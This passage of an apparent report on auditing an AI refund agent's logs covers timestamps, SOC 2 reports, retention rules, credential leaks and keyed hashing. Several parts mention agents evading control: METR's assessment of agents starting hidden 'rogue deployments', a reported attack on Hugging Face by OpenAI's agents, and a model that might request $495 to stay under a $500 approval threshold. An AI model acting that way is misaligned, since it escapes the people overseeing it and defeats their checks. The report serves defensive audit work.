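The payout may have come a second before the approval. Clocks of this quality can show which event came first only when the recorded times are more than four seconds apart.

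Sharif recommends that organisations synchronise their clocks over the network, monitor them for drift, compare their times with those of other systems and flag sudden jumps. He also requires that no record in a session has an earlier time than the record before it. This rule catches a record inserted with a time that is out of order, but not a clock that is always an hour slow or a whole session that somebody invented afterwards with its times in order. Synchronisation can also break the rule when it sets a fast clock back. The gateway should then log the correction and leave the out-of-order times unchanged.

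Matching identifiers don't establish the order of the records either. All three records of the $900 refund contain the request's hash, 4be1…, which shows that they concern the same request. An approval that the gateway wrote an hour after the payout would contain the same hash.

A reference from one record to another does not always prove that the other record existed first. In Sharif's format, the record of a result should cite the identifier of the record that authorised the action. That identifier is a random number that does not depend on the record's contents. A gateway could therefore pay first, put a new identifier in the payment record, and write the approval under that identifier later. Requiring the payment record to contain the approval record's hash instead would prevent this.

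The claim should specify a time zone for the start and end of the quarter. If the retailer counts days in New York time and the processor in UTC, their days start four hours apart in summer. At 12.3 large payouts a day, they would disagree about whether to count about two payouts at each end of the quarter.

### Stolen keys and the log's clock

Someone who steals a signing key can write any date into a record before signing it. Figuera's protocol, Sello, therefore bases trust in a key on the time at which the public log accepted the receipt, which the thief can't backdate, rather than on the signer's date.

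Suppose the processor issued Sello receipts, a thief copied its key on 5 September, and the processor revoked the key from 10 September.

| Receipt | Signer's date | Log's date | Result under Sello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3 September | 3 September | Accepted |
| Forged, sent before revocation | 3 September | 7 September | Accepted |
| Forged, sent after revocation | 3 September | 20 September | Rejected |
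| Genuine, sent to the log late | 9 September | 11 September | Rejected |

All four receipts would pass if checked only by the signer's date, since each is dated before the revocation. Checking the log's date exposes the third receipt. It also lets an owner keep older genuine receipts, which she would lose if she rejected everything signed with the stolen key.

The rule still gives the wrong answer in the second and fourth cases. Figuera acknowledges that forgeries logged between the theft and the revocation will pass. The fourth case arises because services send receipts in the background, and they can make it rarer by sending them promptly. A reviewer who sees both dates can do a little better than the rule, because a four-day gap between them, as in the second case, is a reason to ask questions.

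Figuera believes the rule is new to public logs and to agent receipts, but RFC 3161 already described the underlying idea as a use for timestamps. A signature can remain valid if a timestamp token shows that it existed before the key was revoked.

### One date or a whole period

Reports that cover many records need the same care with dates. Companies that run software for others often commission a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines their controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls operated effectively over a period, often between three and twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results.

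METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* is a Type 1 report on the platform that the research organisation uses to evaluate AI models. It describes the platform as of 1 August 2025. The auditor, Insight Assurance, signed its opinion on 16 December, so the opinion applied to the platform as it had been 137 days earlier.

The auditor concluded that the controls were suitably designed to meet METR's security commitments, provided that the controls operated effectively on 1 August and that Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, applied the controls that METR's design assumes. The auditor's opinion does not cover whether either condition was met.

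METR's rule is to remove departing staff's access within three days. For a Type 1 report, the auditor can judge whether that rule, if staff follow it, would keep former employees out. For a Type 2 report, she would also check whether staff followed it, by listing everyone who left during the period and comparing each person's last day with the day their access ended. If nobody left, she would have nothing to test and should report that.

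The auditor also warns against projecting the conclusion into the future, because controls may become inadequate as conditions change. According to its description of the platform, METR has already made one such change by moving its main evaluation work from an older system, Vivaria, to Inspect Action after 1 August.

Readers should take the dates from the opinion, not from the surrounding text. One line elsewhere in METR's report refers to the criteria "throughout the period August 1, 2025", which uses the wording of a Type 2 report, a kind that covers a period, but gives only a single day.

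### Splitting the refund period at the change of model

A report on the refund approvals would have to be a Type 2 report that divides the quarter at the change of model on 14 August.

| | First model | Second model | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payout dates | 1 July to 13 August | 14 August to 30 September | 1 July to 30 September |
| Days | 44 | 48 | 92 |
| Approved payouts | 520 | 610 | 1,130 |
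| Approved payouts per day | 11.8 | 12.7 | 12.3 |

All 1,130 approvals support the claim about the quarter, but a customer who wants to know about the retailer's current agent has only 610 approvals over 48 days as evidence.

Some of the earlier evidence still applies. The gateway holds any request above $500 no matter which model sends it, so if its software and rule stayed the same, a July test of the threshold is still evidence for September. Evidence about the approvers applies less well. The second model might write more persuasive summaries, and employees who caught bad requests from the first model might miss them. The second model might also learn to ask for $495, which the gateway would not hold. If the reviewer sampled approvals only from July, she would learn nothing about either possibility.

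She should also date the six unmatched payouts. If all six came after 14 August, there would be 6 among the 616 large payouts with the second model and none among the 520 with the first. She would then look for something the second model does differently.

A few refunds will be requested before the change and paid after it. If the first model requested a refund on 13 August and an employee approved it the next morning, the payout falls in the second part. The retailer can list these cases only if its records name the model. Sharif requires every record to state the version of the agent's software but makes the model's identifier optional. If the retailer changed the model but not the version number, its log could follow his format exactly and show no change on 14 August.

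Frequent model changes leave less evidence of how controls worked with each model. A retailer that replaced its model every three weeks would still have plenty of approvals for each one, about 258, but a control that operates once a week would have only three events per model. The retailer can test such rarely used controls after each change, although a test is weaker evidence than real use.

### How long a finding stays usable

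A sound finding about July stays true of July, but it can become an unreliable guide to what the agent will do now, and how quickly depends on what changes. The retailer could state that its finding describes the current agent as long as the model, instructions, tools, gateway rule and payment keys remain as they were on 30 September. If the retailer rents its model, it must rely on the supplier's assurance that the model is unchanged, so the finding should also have an expiry date.

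Companies with a Type 2 report often issue a bridge letter to cover the months since the report's period ended. In it, managers state whether their controls have changed materially. Customers can use the letter to decide what to ask about, but no auditor has tested the company's statements.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 29 days, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. It assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time and information about how they used and monitored them. METR examined whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against attempts to detect and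 stop them.

The assessment window defines which models and safeguards METR's conclusion covers. It differs from the period of a Type 2 report because METR assessed risk rather than testing every event that a control should have caught. METR assessed each company as a whole, on a schedule that does not depend on model releases. That suits internal agents, which may run for months before the public hears of them.

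METR also expected its conclusion to become outdated. It predicted that rogue deployments could become substantially more robust within months, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July, 117 days after the end of the period METR assessed. Anyone judging OpenAI's agents in July needed newer evidence, though the attack doesn't show that METR was wrong about March.

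### Keeping records long enough to review them

A reviewer can test a period only if its oldest records still exist when she gets to them. The retailer therefore has to keep each record for at least the length of the period plus the time the review takes. Suppose the reviewer finishes on 15 December, 76 days after the quarter ends:

```
Quarter:   92 + 76 = 168 days
Year:     365 + 76 = 441 days
```

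The usual retention times often fall short of this.

| Rule or default | Retention | Enough for the quarter? | Enough for a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common default at model suppliers | About 30 days or less | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | At least six months | Yes, by about two weeks | No |
| Payment-card industry's security standard | At least 12 months | Yes | No |

Companies that sell access to models often delete customers' prompts and the models' answers after about a month, though terms differ and change. If the supplier keeps records for thirty days, then by 30 September it will have deleted everything from before 31 August, including every conversation with the first model. The retailer therefore has to save its own copy as conversations happen.

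PCI DSS, the payment card standard, applies to systems that handle card data or can affect its security, which may include the gateway. It requires twelve months of audit logs, with the latest three months available immediately. METR follows the same pattern with its security alerts. But twelve months is too short for a report on a full year if deletion continues during the review, because January's records start to disappear as the reviewer begins. She can test some records during the year, or the retailer can suspend deletion until the review ends.

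### What the EU AI Act requires

Several articles of the AI Act set rules on logs for high-risk systems. Help Net Security's examples include agents that score credit applications or filter job applicants. A provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it.

| Article | Duty | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime | None stated |
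| 18 | Providers keep technical documentation | 10 years |
| 19 | Providers keep the automatic logs under their control | Six months |
| 26(6) | Deployers keep the automatic logs under their control | Six months |

The Act prescribes little about what logs must contain, as the European Commission's *Article 12* page shows. Logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation in use. Only systems for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, must record the start and end of each use. Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.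 Both articles also require a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, so six months may be too short.

Sharif's draft gets several of these points wrong. It places the six-month minimum in Article 12(1). It treats Article 12(2) as requiring logs to conform to recognised standards, but that paragraph only lists the three purposes. It cites a non-existent Article 12(1)(c) for recording the period of each use, and treats that duty as general. His advice to keep high-risk logs for twelve months may be sensible, but it is his own recommendation. An organisation that copied his summary into its compliance file would claim to meet duties that the Act does not contain.

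Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, written in spring 2026 by the developer of a logging tool, gives 2 August 2026 as the deadline for the main group of high-risk systems, which was correct at the time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed that deadline. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Sharif's draft, dated three weeks later, still gives the old deadline.

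| High-risk systems | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, or safety components of them | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change of design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, if already in use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

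The refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system, so these articles don't bind the retailer. If it were, it would be unclear how the third row applies, because the Act has no explicit rule on whether replacing the agent's model is a significant change of design.

### The pull towards deletion

The General Data Protection Regulation, by contrast, lets an organisation keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires. The AI Act does not override this limit. Both of its six-month rules apply unless other law, "in particular" data-protection law, provides otherwise, and the European Union restated in the Omnibus that its privacy rules apply to personal data handled under the Act. In *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, the German privacy blog datenschutz-notizen treats six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules. To keep personal data for longer, a deployer needs its own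 reason, such as a review in progress.

According to METR's report, the organisation keeps security alerts for at least a year, but it has also used short retention as one way to protect its partners' sensitive data.

The retailer can reconcile the two by setting a different time for each kind of record. The periods here are invented:

| Record | Keep until |
|---|---|
| Customer's complaint and what the approver saw | The review ends, or any dispute about the refund is settled |
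| Approval records, with codes in place of names | 18 months after the decision |
| Table that links codes to employees | The last approval record that uses them is gone |
| Final count and hash for each quarter | Five years |

The complaint is the most sensitive record and is removed first, so the first reviewer should write down whether each approval she tested was right, and why, while she can still read the complaint.

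The schedule also needs exceptions. Once the retailer learns of the six unmatched payouts, it should suspend deletion of everything connected with them. Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office can also require companies it supervises to keep any data it considers necessary for checking their compliance.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists proof of log retention among the evidence that smaller companies are likely to lack. A written policy doesn't prove that a company keeps its logs, but a reviewer can test the policy by asking on 15 December for a record from 1 July. If the company has deleted the record, she should ask for a dated note of what it deleted and under which rule, because without one she can't tell routine deletion from concealment.

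## Keeping credentials and confidential content out of the record

The retailer deletes customers' complaints early so there is less to leak. But a complaint or a working payment key can leak within a day of the gateway recording it, sometimes from a copy somebody made as evidence.

### Support files and build logs

Okta runs sign-in services for other companies. To diagnose a fault, its support staff may ask a customer for a HAR file, a recording of the traffic between a web browser and a website. These files can contain session tokens, which let anyone who has them act as the signed-in user. Bradbury (2023) reported in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that an intruder had access to files from 134 customers between 28 September and 17 October 2023. The intruder used tokens from HAR files to hijack sessions at five of those customers.

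Okta's investigators missed the downloads for 14 days, although the support system had logged them. They were looking for the event logged when someone opens a file from a support case, but the intruder had gone directly to the Files tab, which produces a different type of event. BeyondTrust, a customer, then gave Okta a suspicious IP address that led it to the other downloads. Okta's later update, *October Customer Support Security Incident*, added that the intruder had taken a report containing names and email addresses.

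Okta revoked the tokens in the stolen files and released a feature that makes administrators sign in again if their network changes. A support page from Auth0, which Okta owns, describes a tool that tries to redact HAR files as customers upload them. *Export sanitized HARs by default*, a change to Chromium, the software behind Chrome, leaves cookies and authorization headers out of exported HAR files unless the user asks for them.

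On 14 March 2025, secrets began leaking through the build logs of software projects on GitHub, a site for storing and building code. Projects there use ready-made scripts called actions to test and publish their work. An attacker had altered a popular action, tj-actions/changed-files, so that it searched the build computer's memory for secrets and printed them in the log. *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists access keys, GitHub and npm tokens and private RSA keys among the secrets at risk. Anyone could read the logs of public projects, and Legit Security warned that contractors with read access could take secrets from private ones.

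GitHub normally replaces known secrets with asterisks in logs. The attacker's script encoded the secrets twice in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, so the text in the log no longer matched the known secrets.

GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, found 276 affected runs and 603 exposed secrets. Of the secrets, 466 (77 per cent) were temporary GitHub tokens, which expire when the job ends or after 24 hours. The company tested the secrets and could confirm only 1 per cent as valid. Short lifetimes and quick revocation probably limited the harm.

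By then, project owners had deleted the logs of 256 runs, a step that GitGuardian recommends. Deletion keeps people who look later from finding the secrets, but it also destroys the record of what those builds did. An organisation that needs its log as evidence should first revoke the leaked key, so that the copy in the log no longer works, and then restrict access to the log.

GitHub (2025) later let administrators block specific actions and require projects to use a hash to specify the exact version of each action they run. Developers had not specified the version by hash in about 70 per cent of the code changes that GitGuardian examined.

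### Secrets in agent transcripts

Agents read files, run commands and pass on what they find, so secrets can end up in their transcripts by accident. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) examined 45 real sessions with coding agents. They found strings that looked like credentials in 1.3 per cent of raw records (1,326 of 102,233), but in 16 of the 45 sessions. Many of the strings were repeats or doubtful matches, and the 208 high-confidence matches contained only five distinct tokens.

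Secrets enter these records in several ways:

- **People type them in.** Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) lists chat logs among the places where credentials leak. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, describes 230,935 logged sessions in which security professionals routinely pasted live credentials into prompts, knowing that the software kept logs.
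- **Programs print them.** According to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), add-on "skills" can print a credential to their output, which the agent then reads into its context.
- **Web addresses contain them.** *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) found that one platform put each agent's secret in a web address, and that its default settings logged those addresses.
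- **Approval records keep them.** TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports on research by the security firm Lakera. If a developer chooses to always allow a command, Claude Code saves the command in a hidden file, including any key typed in it. Some developers then published that file with their software.

The last case is the closest to the refund gateway, because the leaking file was itself a record of what a person had approved.

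Agents also publish secrets themselves. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, *Agents in the Wild* (2026) counted 572 matches for API-key patterns across 101 agents. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that counts of exposed secrets depend on what the detector covers, what it treats as a secret and whether it removes duplicates. A match doesn't show that a credential was live.

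Cleaning the readable text of a transcript before publishing it may leave private data in the encrypted reasoning blocks, which the cleaning tools cannot reach. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found private data in 0.3 per cent of 315,320 such blocks from published transcripts.

### Choosing what to record

The retailer can handle each sensitive field in one of five ways, in this order of preference:

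1. Do not collect it.
2. Record a reference or a category in its place.
3. Mask part of it.
4. Replace it with a random code and keep the table of codes elsewhere (tokenisation).
5. Encrypt it.

The order reflects how much a thief could recover. A value that the gateway never stored cannot leak from its log. A code protects a value only while the table linking the two stays secret, and anyone who gets the key can read encrypted content in full.

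| Field | What the retailer keeps for the $900 refund | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's phone number and address | Nothing | Not collected |
| Payment key | Key RK-2, may issue refunds, expires 30 September | Reference |
| Agent's access token | Serial number, permissions and expiry time | Reference |
| Reason for the refund | "Damaged on arrival" | Category |
| Customer's card number | Last four digits | Masking |
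| Customer's name | C-2208 | Random code |
| Complaint and the approver's screen | A fingerprint in the log, with the content in a separate store | Encryption |
| Amount | $900 | Recorded in full |

The record keeps the exact amount because the claim depends on it. If the record gave only "above $500", the reviewer could tell that the rule applied but couldn't match the approval to a payout in the processor's ledger.

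The two references show why secrets are never needed as evidence. The reviewer can use the key's identifier to see which key the gateway used, its scope to see what the key could do, and its expiry date to see whether it was valid on 3 September. The identifier should be the processor's own, so that she can look it up in the processor's list of keys. If she doubts that a key worked as described, she can ask the processor and doesn't need to see the key.

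Whether to keep the model's reasoning is harder to decide. The approval rule doesn't depend on it, so the retailer could leave it out of the evidence for this claim. But METR could not have reconstructed what the agents did at Hugging Face without transcripts of their reasoning and actions. The retailer might reasonably keep transcripts for a short time in a separate encrypted store, where only investigators can open them.

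Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, a manual for a platform that runs agents, describes an audit log that follows the first two methods. Each type of security event has a fixed list of fields, which excludes tool arguments, prompts, model answers, authorization headers and cookies. When a request uses an API key, the log records the key's identifier. Email addresses appear only in sharing events, to show who received access, and in user identifiers at companies that use email addresses for sign-in.

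A log like this would show that the refund agent called the payment tool but would not show the amount, so the retailer would have to add it. Free-text fields also need attention because Solace records an error message when a tool fails, and such messages sometimes quote the input that caused the failure.

A list of permitted fields is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it excludes new fields by default. If a developer adds a field for customers' dates of birth, a forbidden list lets it into the log until somebody notices. Khan and K S applied a permitted list before storing anything, then scanned the remaining strings for credentials. Their stored log contained no credential matches and took up 20 per cent of the space of the raw transcripts.

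### Why a plain hash does not hide a card number

Developers often replace a sensitive value with its hash. This hides the value only if there are too many possible values for someone to hash them all and compare the results with the recorded hash.

Suppose the gateway logs a well-known 16-digit test card number as 4111 11** **** 1111 and stores a SHA-256 hash of the full number beside it so that engineers can tell cards apart. The six hidden digits allow a million combinations, but card numbers include a check digit to catch typing errors. The check doubles every second digit starting with the first, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds these results to the remaining digits, and the total must end in 0.

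The visible digits contribute 21, so the hidden ones must contribute a number that ends in 9. If the first five hidden digits are 2, 7, 0, 4 and 9, they contribute 4 + 7 + 0 + 4 + 9 = 24, and the sixth has to be 5. Any other choice of five digits also leaves exactly one possible sixth:

```
10^6 combinations / 10 = 100,000 candidates
```

An ordinary laptop can hash 100,000 candidates in about a second, and the one whose hash matches is the card number.

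New York's taxi regulator made this mistake with records of about 173 million trips, which became public in 2014. It had replaced taxi and driver licence numbers with plain MD5 hashes. The numbers followed a few short formats, so there were only about 24 million possibilities. Vijay Pandurangan, a software developer, hashed them all within minutes and could then identify the taxis and drivers in the data. A more modern hash function such as SHA-256 would have made no real difference, because there were so few possible inputs.

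The refund records have a similar weakness if the gateway uses plain hashes. The request's hash, 4be1…, covers the amount and the recipient. Someone who sees the $900 payout and has a list of, say, 200,000 customers could find the recipient by hashing at most 200,000 guesses.

A plain hash protects a long random value, such as a well-made API key, because nobody can guess the value, but it doesn't protect a password that a person chose.

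### Keyed hashes and commitments

The remedy is to mix in a value that a guesser doesn't have. A keyed hash uses one secret key for many records, while a commitment uses a new random number for each record. The retailer stores that number separately from the log.

```
plain hash:   SHA-256(value)
keyed hash:   HMAC-SHA-256(key, value)
commitment:   SHA-256(32-byte random number + value)
```

HMAC is the standard way of combining a key with a hash, and the plus sign here means "followed by".

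| | Plain hash | Keyed hash | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can test a guess | Anyone | Anyone with the key | Anyone with that record's random number |
| Do equal values have equal fingerprints? | Yes | Yes, under the same key | No |
| What is lost if the extra input is destroyed | Nothing to destroy | Every check that relies on the key | The check on that one record |

A keyed hash is convenient for the $900 refund, because its three records must have matching fingerprints of the request. A commitment suits the complaints, which don't have to match anything, because the retailer can show a reviewer one complaint and its random number without exposing the others. If the retailer gave her the key to a keyed hash instead, she could test guesses against every record made with that key.

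For the same reason, people who read the log should not have the key. The retailer can keep it inside a separate service that computes fingerprints for the gateway and never reveals the key. That service should limit and log the requests it receives, because someone who can submit unlimited guesses doesn't need to steal the key. If the key leaks, every fingerprint made with it, including old ones, becomes as weak as a plain hash. Changing the key each quarter limits the damage, but then the reviewer can't match a customer's September refunds with those in October.

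Destroying a key or random number prevents anyone from using the fingerprint to guess the content, but it also prevents the retailer from using it as proof. If a customer disputes the $900 refund in November and the retailer has destroyed the random number, it can still produce a complaint, but it can't prove that the employee saw this one. The retailer should keep the random number for as long as it keeps the complaint. A dishonest retailer might also destroy the number for an embarrassing record and cite privacy, so a reviewer should count any record whose number is gone as untested, whatever the reason.

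### Plain hashes in the Agent Audit Trail draft

The log format in Sharif's draft forbids storing raw inputs, outputs, tool parameters, model reasoning or the full content of an action, and uses SHA-256 hashes in their place. None of these hashes includes a key or a secret random number.

The draft's privacy section says that the hash of the full content "cannot be reversed to recover the original data". This is close to true for a long conversation, but someone could recover a tool call that contains an order number and an amount by guessing the values and comparing hashes. The section also requires organisations to find records that contain personal data "even in hashed form", which implies that hashing may not remove personal data, but the draft offers no safeguard against guessing.

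The draft recommends a nonce, a random value of at least 128 bits, at its three highest security levels. The nonce is meant to detect replayed records, and it does not protect hashed content from guessing because it is not included in the content hashes. Even if it were, anyone who could read the hash could also read the nonce in the same record and include it in each guess.

Anyone can recover two of the hashed values in the draft's own example by trying short inputs, though both values are surely placeholders. One sample input hash begins 9f86d081884c7d65, as does the SHA-256 hash of the word "test". A sample hash of the agent's reasoning begins like the hash of the digit 1.

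An organisation that follows the format can do little to fix this, because the draft defines the fields as SHA-256 hashes and requires the parameter hash for tool calls. Allowing a keyed hash in the same fields would be a small change to the draft.

Halo-record, Brian Kuan's logging package, similarly hashes argument values and keeps a redacted summary of them, according to Help Net Security. If the hash is plain, the summary can make the original values easier to guess, just as the visible digits did with the card number.

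### What payment-card rules require

The payment card industry has dealt with these problems for longer than the makers of agent logs have. Its standard, PCI DSS, treats two kinds of data differently.

| Data | Rule for a merchant |
|---|---|
| Security code, PIN, full contents of the magnetic stripe or its equivalent on the chip | Do not store after authorisation, even encrypted |
| Card number in storage | Keep only if needed, and make it unreadable |
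| Card number on a screen | Show at most the bank's leading digits and the last four, unless someone's job requires more |
| Hash of a card number | Use a keyed hash of the whole number and manage the key |

The first row covers what the standard calls sensitive authentication data. A merchant needs the security code to get a payment authorised, but not to prove later that the bank authorised it, because the bank's approval code proves that. Similarly, the retailer doesn't need a payment key in an agent's log to prove that a payment was authorised, so it can adopt the same rule and never store the key there.

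Merchants may make stored card numbers unreadable by truncation, tokenisation, encryption or hashing. Hashes have had to be keyed since 31 March 2025. If a merchant keeps both a hash and a truncated version of the same number, it must prevent anyone from combining them to recover the full number. This risk has grown as banks have moved to longer codes at the start of card numbers. With the first eight and last four digits visible, only four are hidden, and the check digit narrows the possibilities to 1,000.

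The storage rules also cover logs and backups, where card numbers often turn up by accident. The rules are a good model for secrets and structured data such as account numbers. They help less with a complaint, because confidential details can appear anywhere in it and in any form.

### How reliable automatic redaction is

For free text, organisations depend on software that searches for sensitive material and removes it. In *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023), Basak and colleagues tested nine tools on public code with known secrets. The tool that found the most, Gitleaks, caught 88 per cent of the real secrets, but only 46 per cent of its alerts were correct. For every 100 real secrets, that means:

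```
found:         88
missed:        12
false alarms:  88 / 0.46 - 88 = about 103
```

The tools have changed since then, and agent logs differ from source code, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Software that looks for personal data can do better on text similar to its training data. Dernoncourt and colleagues reported in *De-identification of patient notes with recurrent neural networks* (2017) that a model found 97.4 per cent of the identifying details in a set of US medical records after training on similar records. If the retailer's 1,200 large requests each came with a complaint containing three such details, software with the same detection rate would miss about 94 of the 3,600. The true number might well be higher, because customers write less predictably than doctors.

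Searching for known secrets is more reliable than searching for patterns. *scan-for-secrets 0.1* (Willison, 2026) introduces a tool that takes a list of the user's own keys and looks for them, including in common encodings, in files the user plans to share. The retailer could search every log extract this way before sharing it outside the company. It can't search for a password that a customer typed into a complaint, because it doesn't know the password.

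Removing too much also causes trouble, because a safeguard offers little protection if support staff routinely ask people to switch it off. After browsers began leaving cookies and authorization headers out of HAR files, *What is a HAR file?*, a support page from the software company Posit, told users how to include them again because the company's engineers need them in most cases. Adobe's *How to generate a HAR file* gives similar instructions for when troubleshooting requires them.

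Partial redaction can avoid this. Many session tokens consist of readable details and a signature. Cloudflare, one of the five Okta customers whose sessions the intruder hijacked, published a free tool that can remove just the signature. Without it, the token no longer works, but an engineer can still see who the token was for and when it expired.

A reviewer of the refund agent could also lose evidence if software masks order numbers as if they were card numbers. Suppose the retailer's order numbers have 16 digits, and its software masks any 16-digit number that passes the card check. About one order number in ten passes by chance, so the software would mask the order numbers in about 120 of the 1,200 large requests. If the reviewer uses order numbers to match requests to payouts, she can't test those 120, and under the PCAOB's sampling standard she would ordinarily treat any of them that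 she selects as a deviation.

The redaction software should label what it removes, because a reviewer learns more from "Card number removed" than from a row of asterisks. The reviewer should also ask how many items of each type the software removed, and look at a few originals on the retailer's premises to see whether it removed the right things.

### Deleting content without breaking the chain

A hash chain exposes any change to an old record, so deleting a customer's details from the record would look like tampering. The retailer can avoid this problem by never putting the details in the chain. Record 55,706, the approval of the $900 refund, would contain only a commitment to the complaint. The complaint and its random number would be kept in a separate store. When the complaint has to be deleted, the retailer would delete both and leave the record unchanged. The record's hash would still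 be 1ab8…, matching the reference in the processor's ledger.

If a record contains the content itself, the retailer needs to replace the record with one of Sharif's tombstones, a stub that keeps the original record's hash and signature. The reviewer can see that the hash agrees with the next record, but she can't recompute it because the original no longer exists. She can't use the signature to check the stub either, because it covers the deleted content. Anyone able to edit the log could therefore replace the record of a denied refund with a tombstone and give privacy as the reason. The retailer should have someone other than the gateway's administrator authorise each deletion and sign a dated note of it.

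The stub can also reveal erased content. Sharif recommends keeping the plain hash of the full content after erasure, so that the organisation can later show that the content existed. But if the content was short and predictable, anyone with the stub can hash guesses and compare them with the stored hash. The copy of the record's hash is safer if the original record included a nonce, because nobody can test a guess without the nonce, and deleting the record destroys it unless a backup survives.

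The remaining fingerprint is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation if anyone has reasonable means of linking it to a person, which is the same test as for pseudonyms. A plain hash of a guessable value about a customer will usually meet that test. A commitment also meets it while the retailer still has the complaint and the random number. After the retailer has destroyed every copy of both, the fingerprint alone probably does not. France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, was more cautious in its 2018 guidance on blockchains. It said that destroying the key or random number comes close to erasure, but did not promise that this always satisfies the law.

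Even without the complaint, record 55,706 has a time and a reference that appears beside a payment in the processor's ledger. The processor knows whose card received that payment, and the retailer can probably find out from its order records. The approval record is therefore likely to remain personal data for the retailer, which still has to justify keeping it for the planned 18 months.

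## Letting a reviewer check content that stays confidential

The log shows that an authorised employee approved the $900 refund, but not whether the customer's complaint justified it. To judge that, a reviewer has to check content that the retailer has good reason to keep private. Some methods let her check it without reading it, and others let her read it but restrict what she can take away or publish.

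| Method | What the reviewer learns | Whom or what she must trust | What can still be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening selected fields | The opened fields | The gateway that wrote the record | Anything in the closed fields |
| Encrypting to a named reviewer | Everything encrypted for her | The gateway that encrypted it | Content that nobody encrypted for her |
| Agreed check in protected hardware | The agreed answer, such as a total | The chip, the program and the source of the data | Data that never went in, and anything the check doesn't ask |
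| Zero-knowledge proof | That one stated property holds | The program that states the property, and the gateway | Whether the record was true |
| Supervised reading | Whatever the owner shows her | The owner, to show genuine and complete files | Files she doesn't know to ask for |
| Tiers of access | What her tier allows | Whoever assigns the tiers | Everything above her tier |
| Public summary of a private report | For the public, the conclusions | The reviewer | Evidence, and sometimes findings |

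### Opening some fields of a record

SD-JWT, a format that the IETF published as RFC 9901 in 2025, lets the holder of a signed record show some of its fields and keep the others closed. One use is a digital identity card that proves a person's age without revealing her address. It relies on a separate commitment to each field, and for the refund gateway it would work like this:

1. The gateway picks a new random number for each field.
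2. It hashes the random number, the field's name and its value together to get a fingerprint.
3. It sorts the fingerprints, so that their order gives nothing away, puts them in the record and signs it.
4. The retailer sends the reviewer the signed record, with the random numbers, names and values of the fields it wants to open.
5. She hashes each opened field and looks for the result in the signed record.

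Suppose the gateway wrote the approval of the $900 refund this way. The random numbers and fingerprints here are invented.

| Field | Value | Random number | Fingerprint | Opened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $900 | 7Qx2… | b26e… | Yes |
| Approver's role | Refund approver, limit $2,000 | m40T… | 3fa9… | Yes |
| Approver | A-17 | Zc9k… | 88d1… | No |
| Customer | C-2208 | u5Wd… | 07c4… | No |

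The reviewer receives this:

```
Signed record 55,706
  outcome:       approved
  fingerprints:  07c4…  3fa9…  88d1…  b26e…

Opened fields
  7Qx2…   amount          $900
  m40T…   approver role   refund approver, limit $2,000
```

She hashes the two opened lines and gets b26e… and 3fa9…. Both hashes are in the signed record, so the opened values are the ones the gateway signed. She can't guess the values behind the other two fingerprints because she doesn't have their random numbers. The hash that the retailer sends to the processor covers the fingerprints and not the values, so it stays the same whichever fields the retailer opens.

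If the retailer opens the same two fields in all 1,130 approvals, the reviewer can compare every amount with the ledger and with the approver's limit without learning any customer's name. For this to work, the processor must leave the recipients out of her copy of the ledger, and the request's fingerprint, 4be1…, must be a keyed hash, because otherwise she could use it to identify customers.

The main weakness is that the retailer decides which fields to open. If the gateway also recorded that the approver had overridden a fraud warning, the retailer could leave that field closed. SD-JWT also allows dummy fingerprints, which hide the number of fields. The reviewer should therefore get a list of every field the gateway writes and choose the ones she needs before she sees any records.

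### Encrypting content to a named reviewer

A complaint is a block of free text, so opening selected fields doesn't help much. Instead, the gateway could encrypt each complaint with the reviewer's public key and send it to her when the employee decides. Figuera sketches something similar for his receipts, with a regulator as the second reader. By the end of the quarter the reviewer has all 1,200 encrypted complaints, so the retailer can't hold back awkward ones when she picks 60 to read.

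The reviewer should decrypt a few of the files in the first week, since a file of random characters looks just like an encrypted complaint. Each file should also contain the random number used for the commitment in the log, so that she can check that nobody has substituted a more convincing complaint for her to read.

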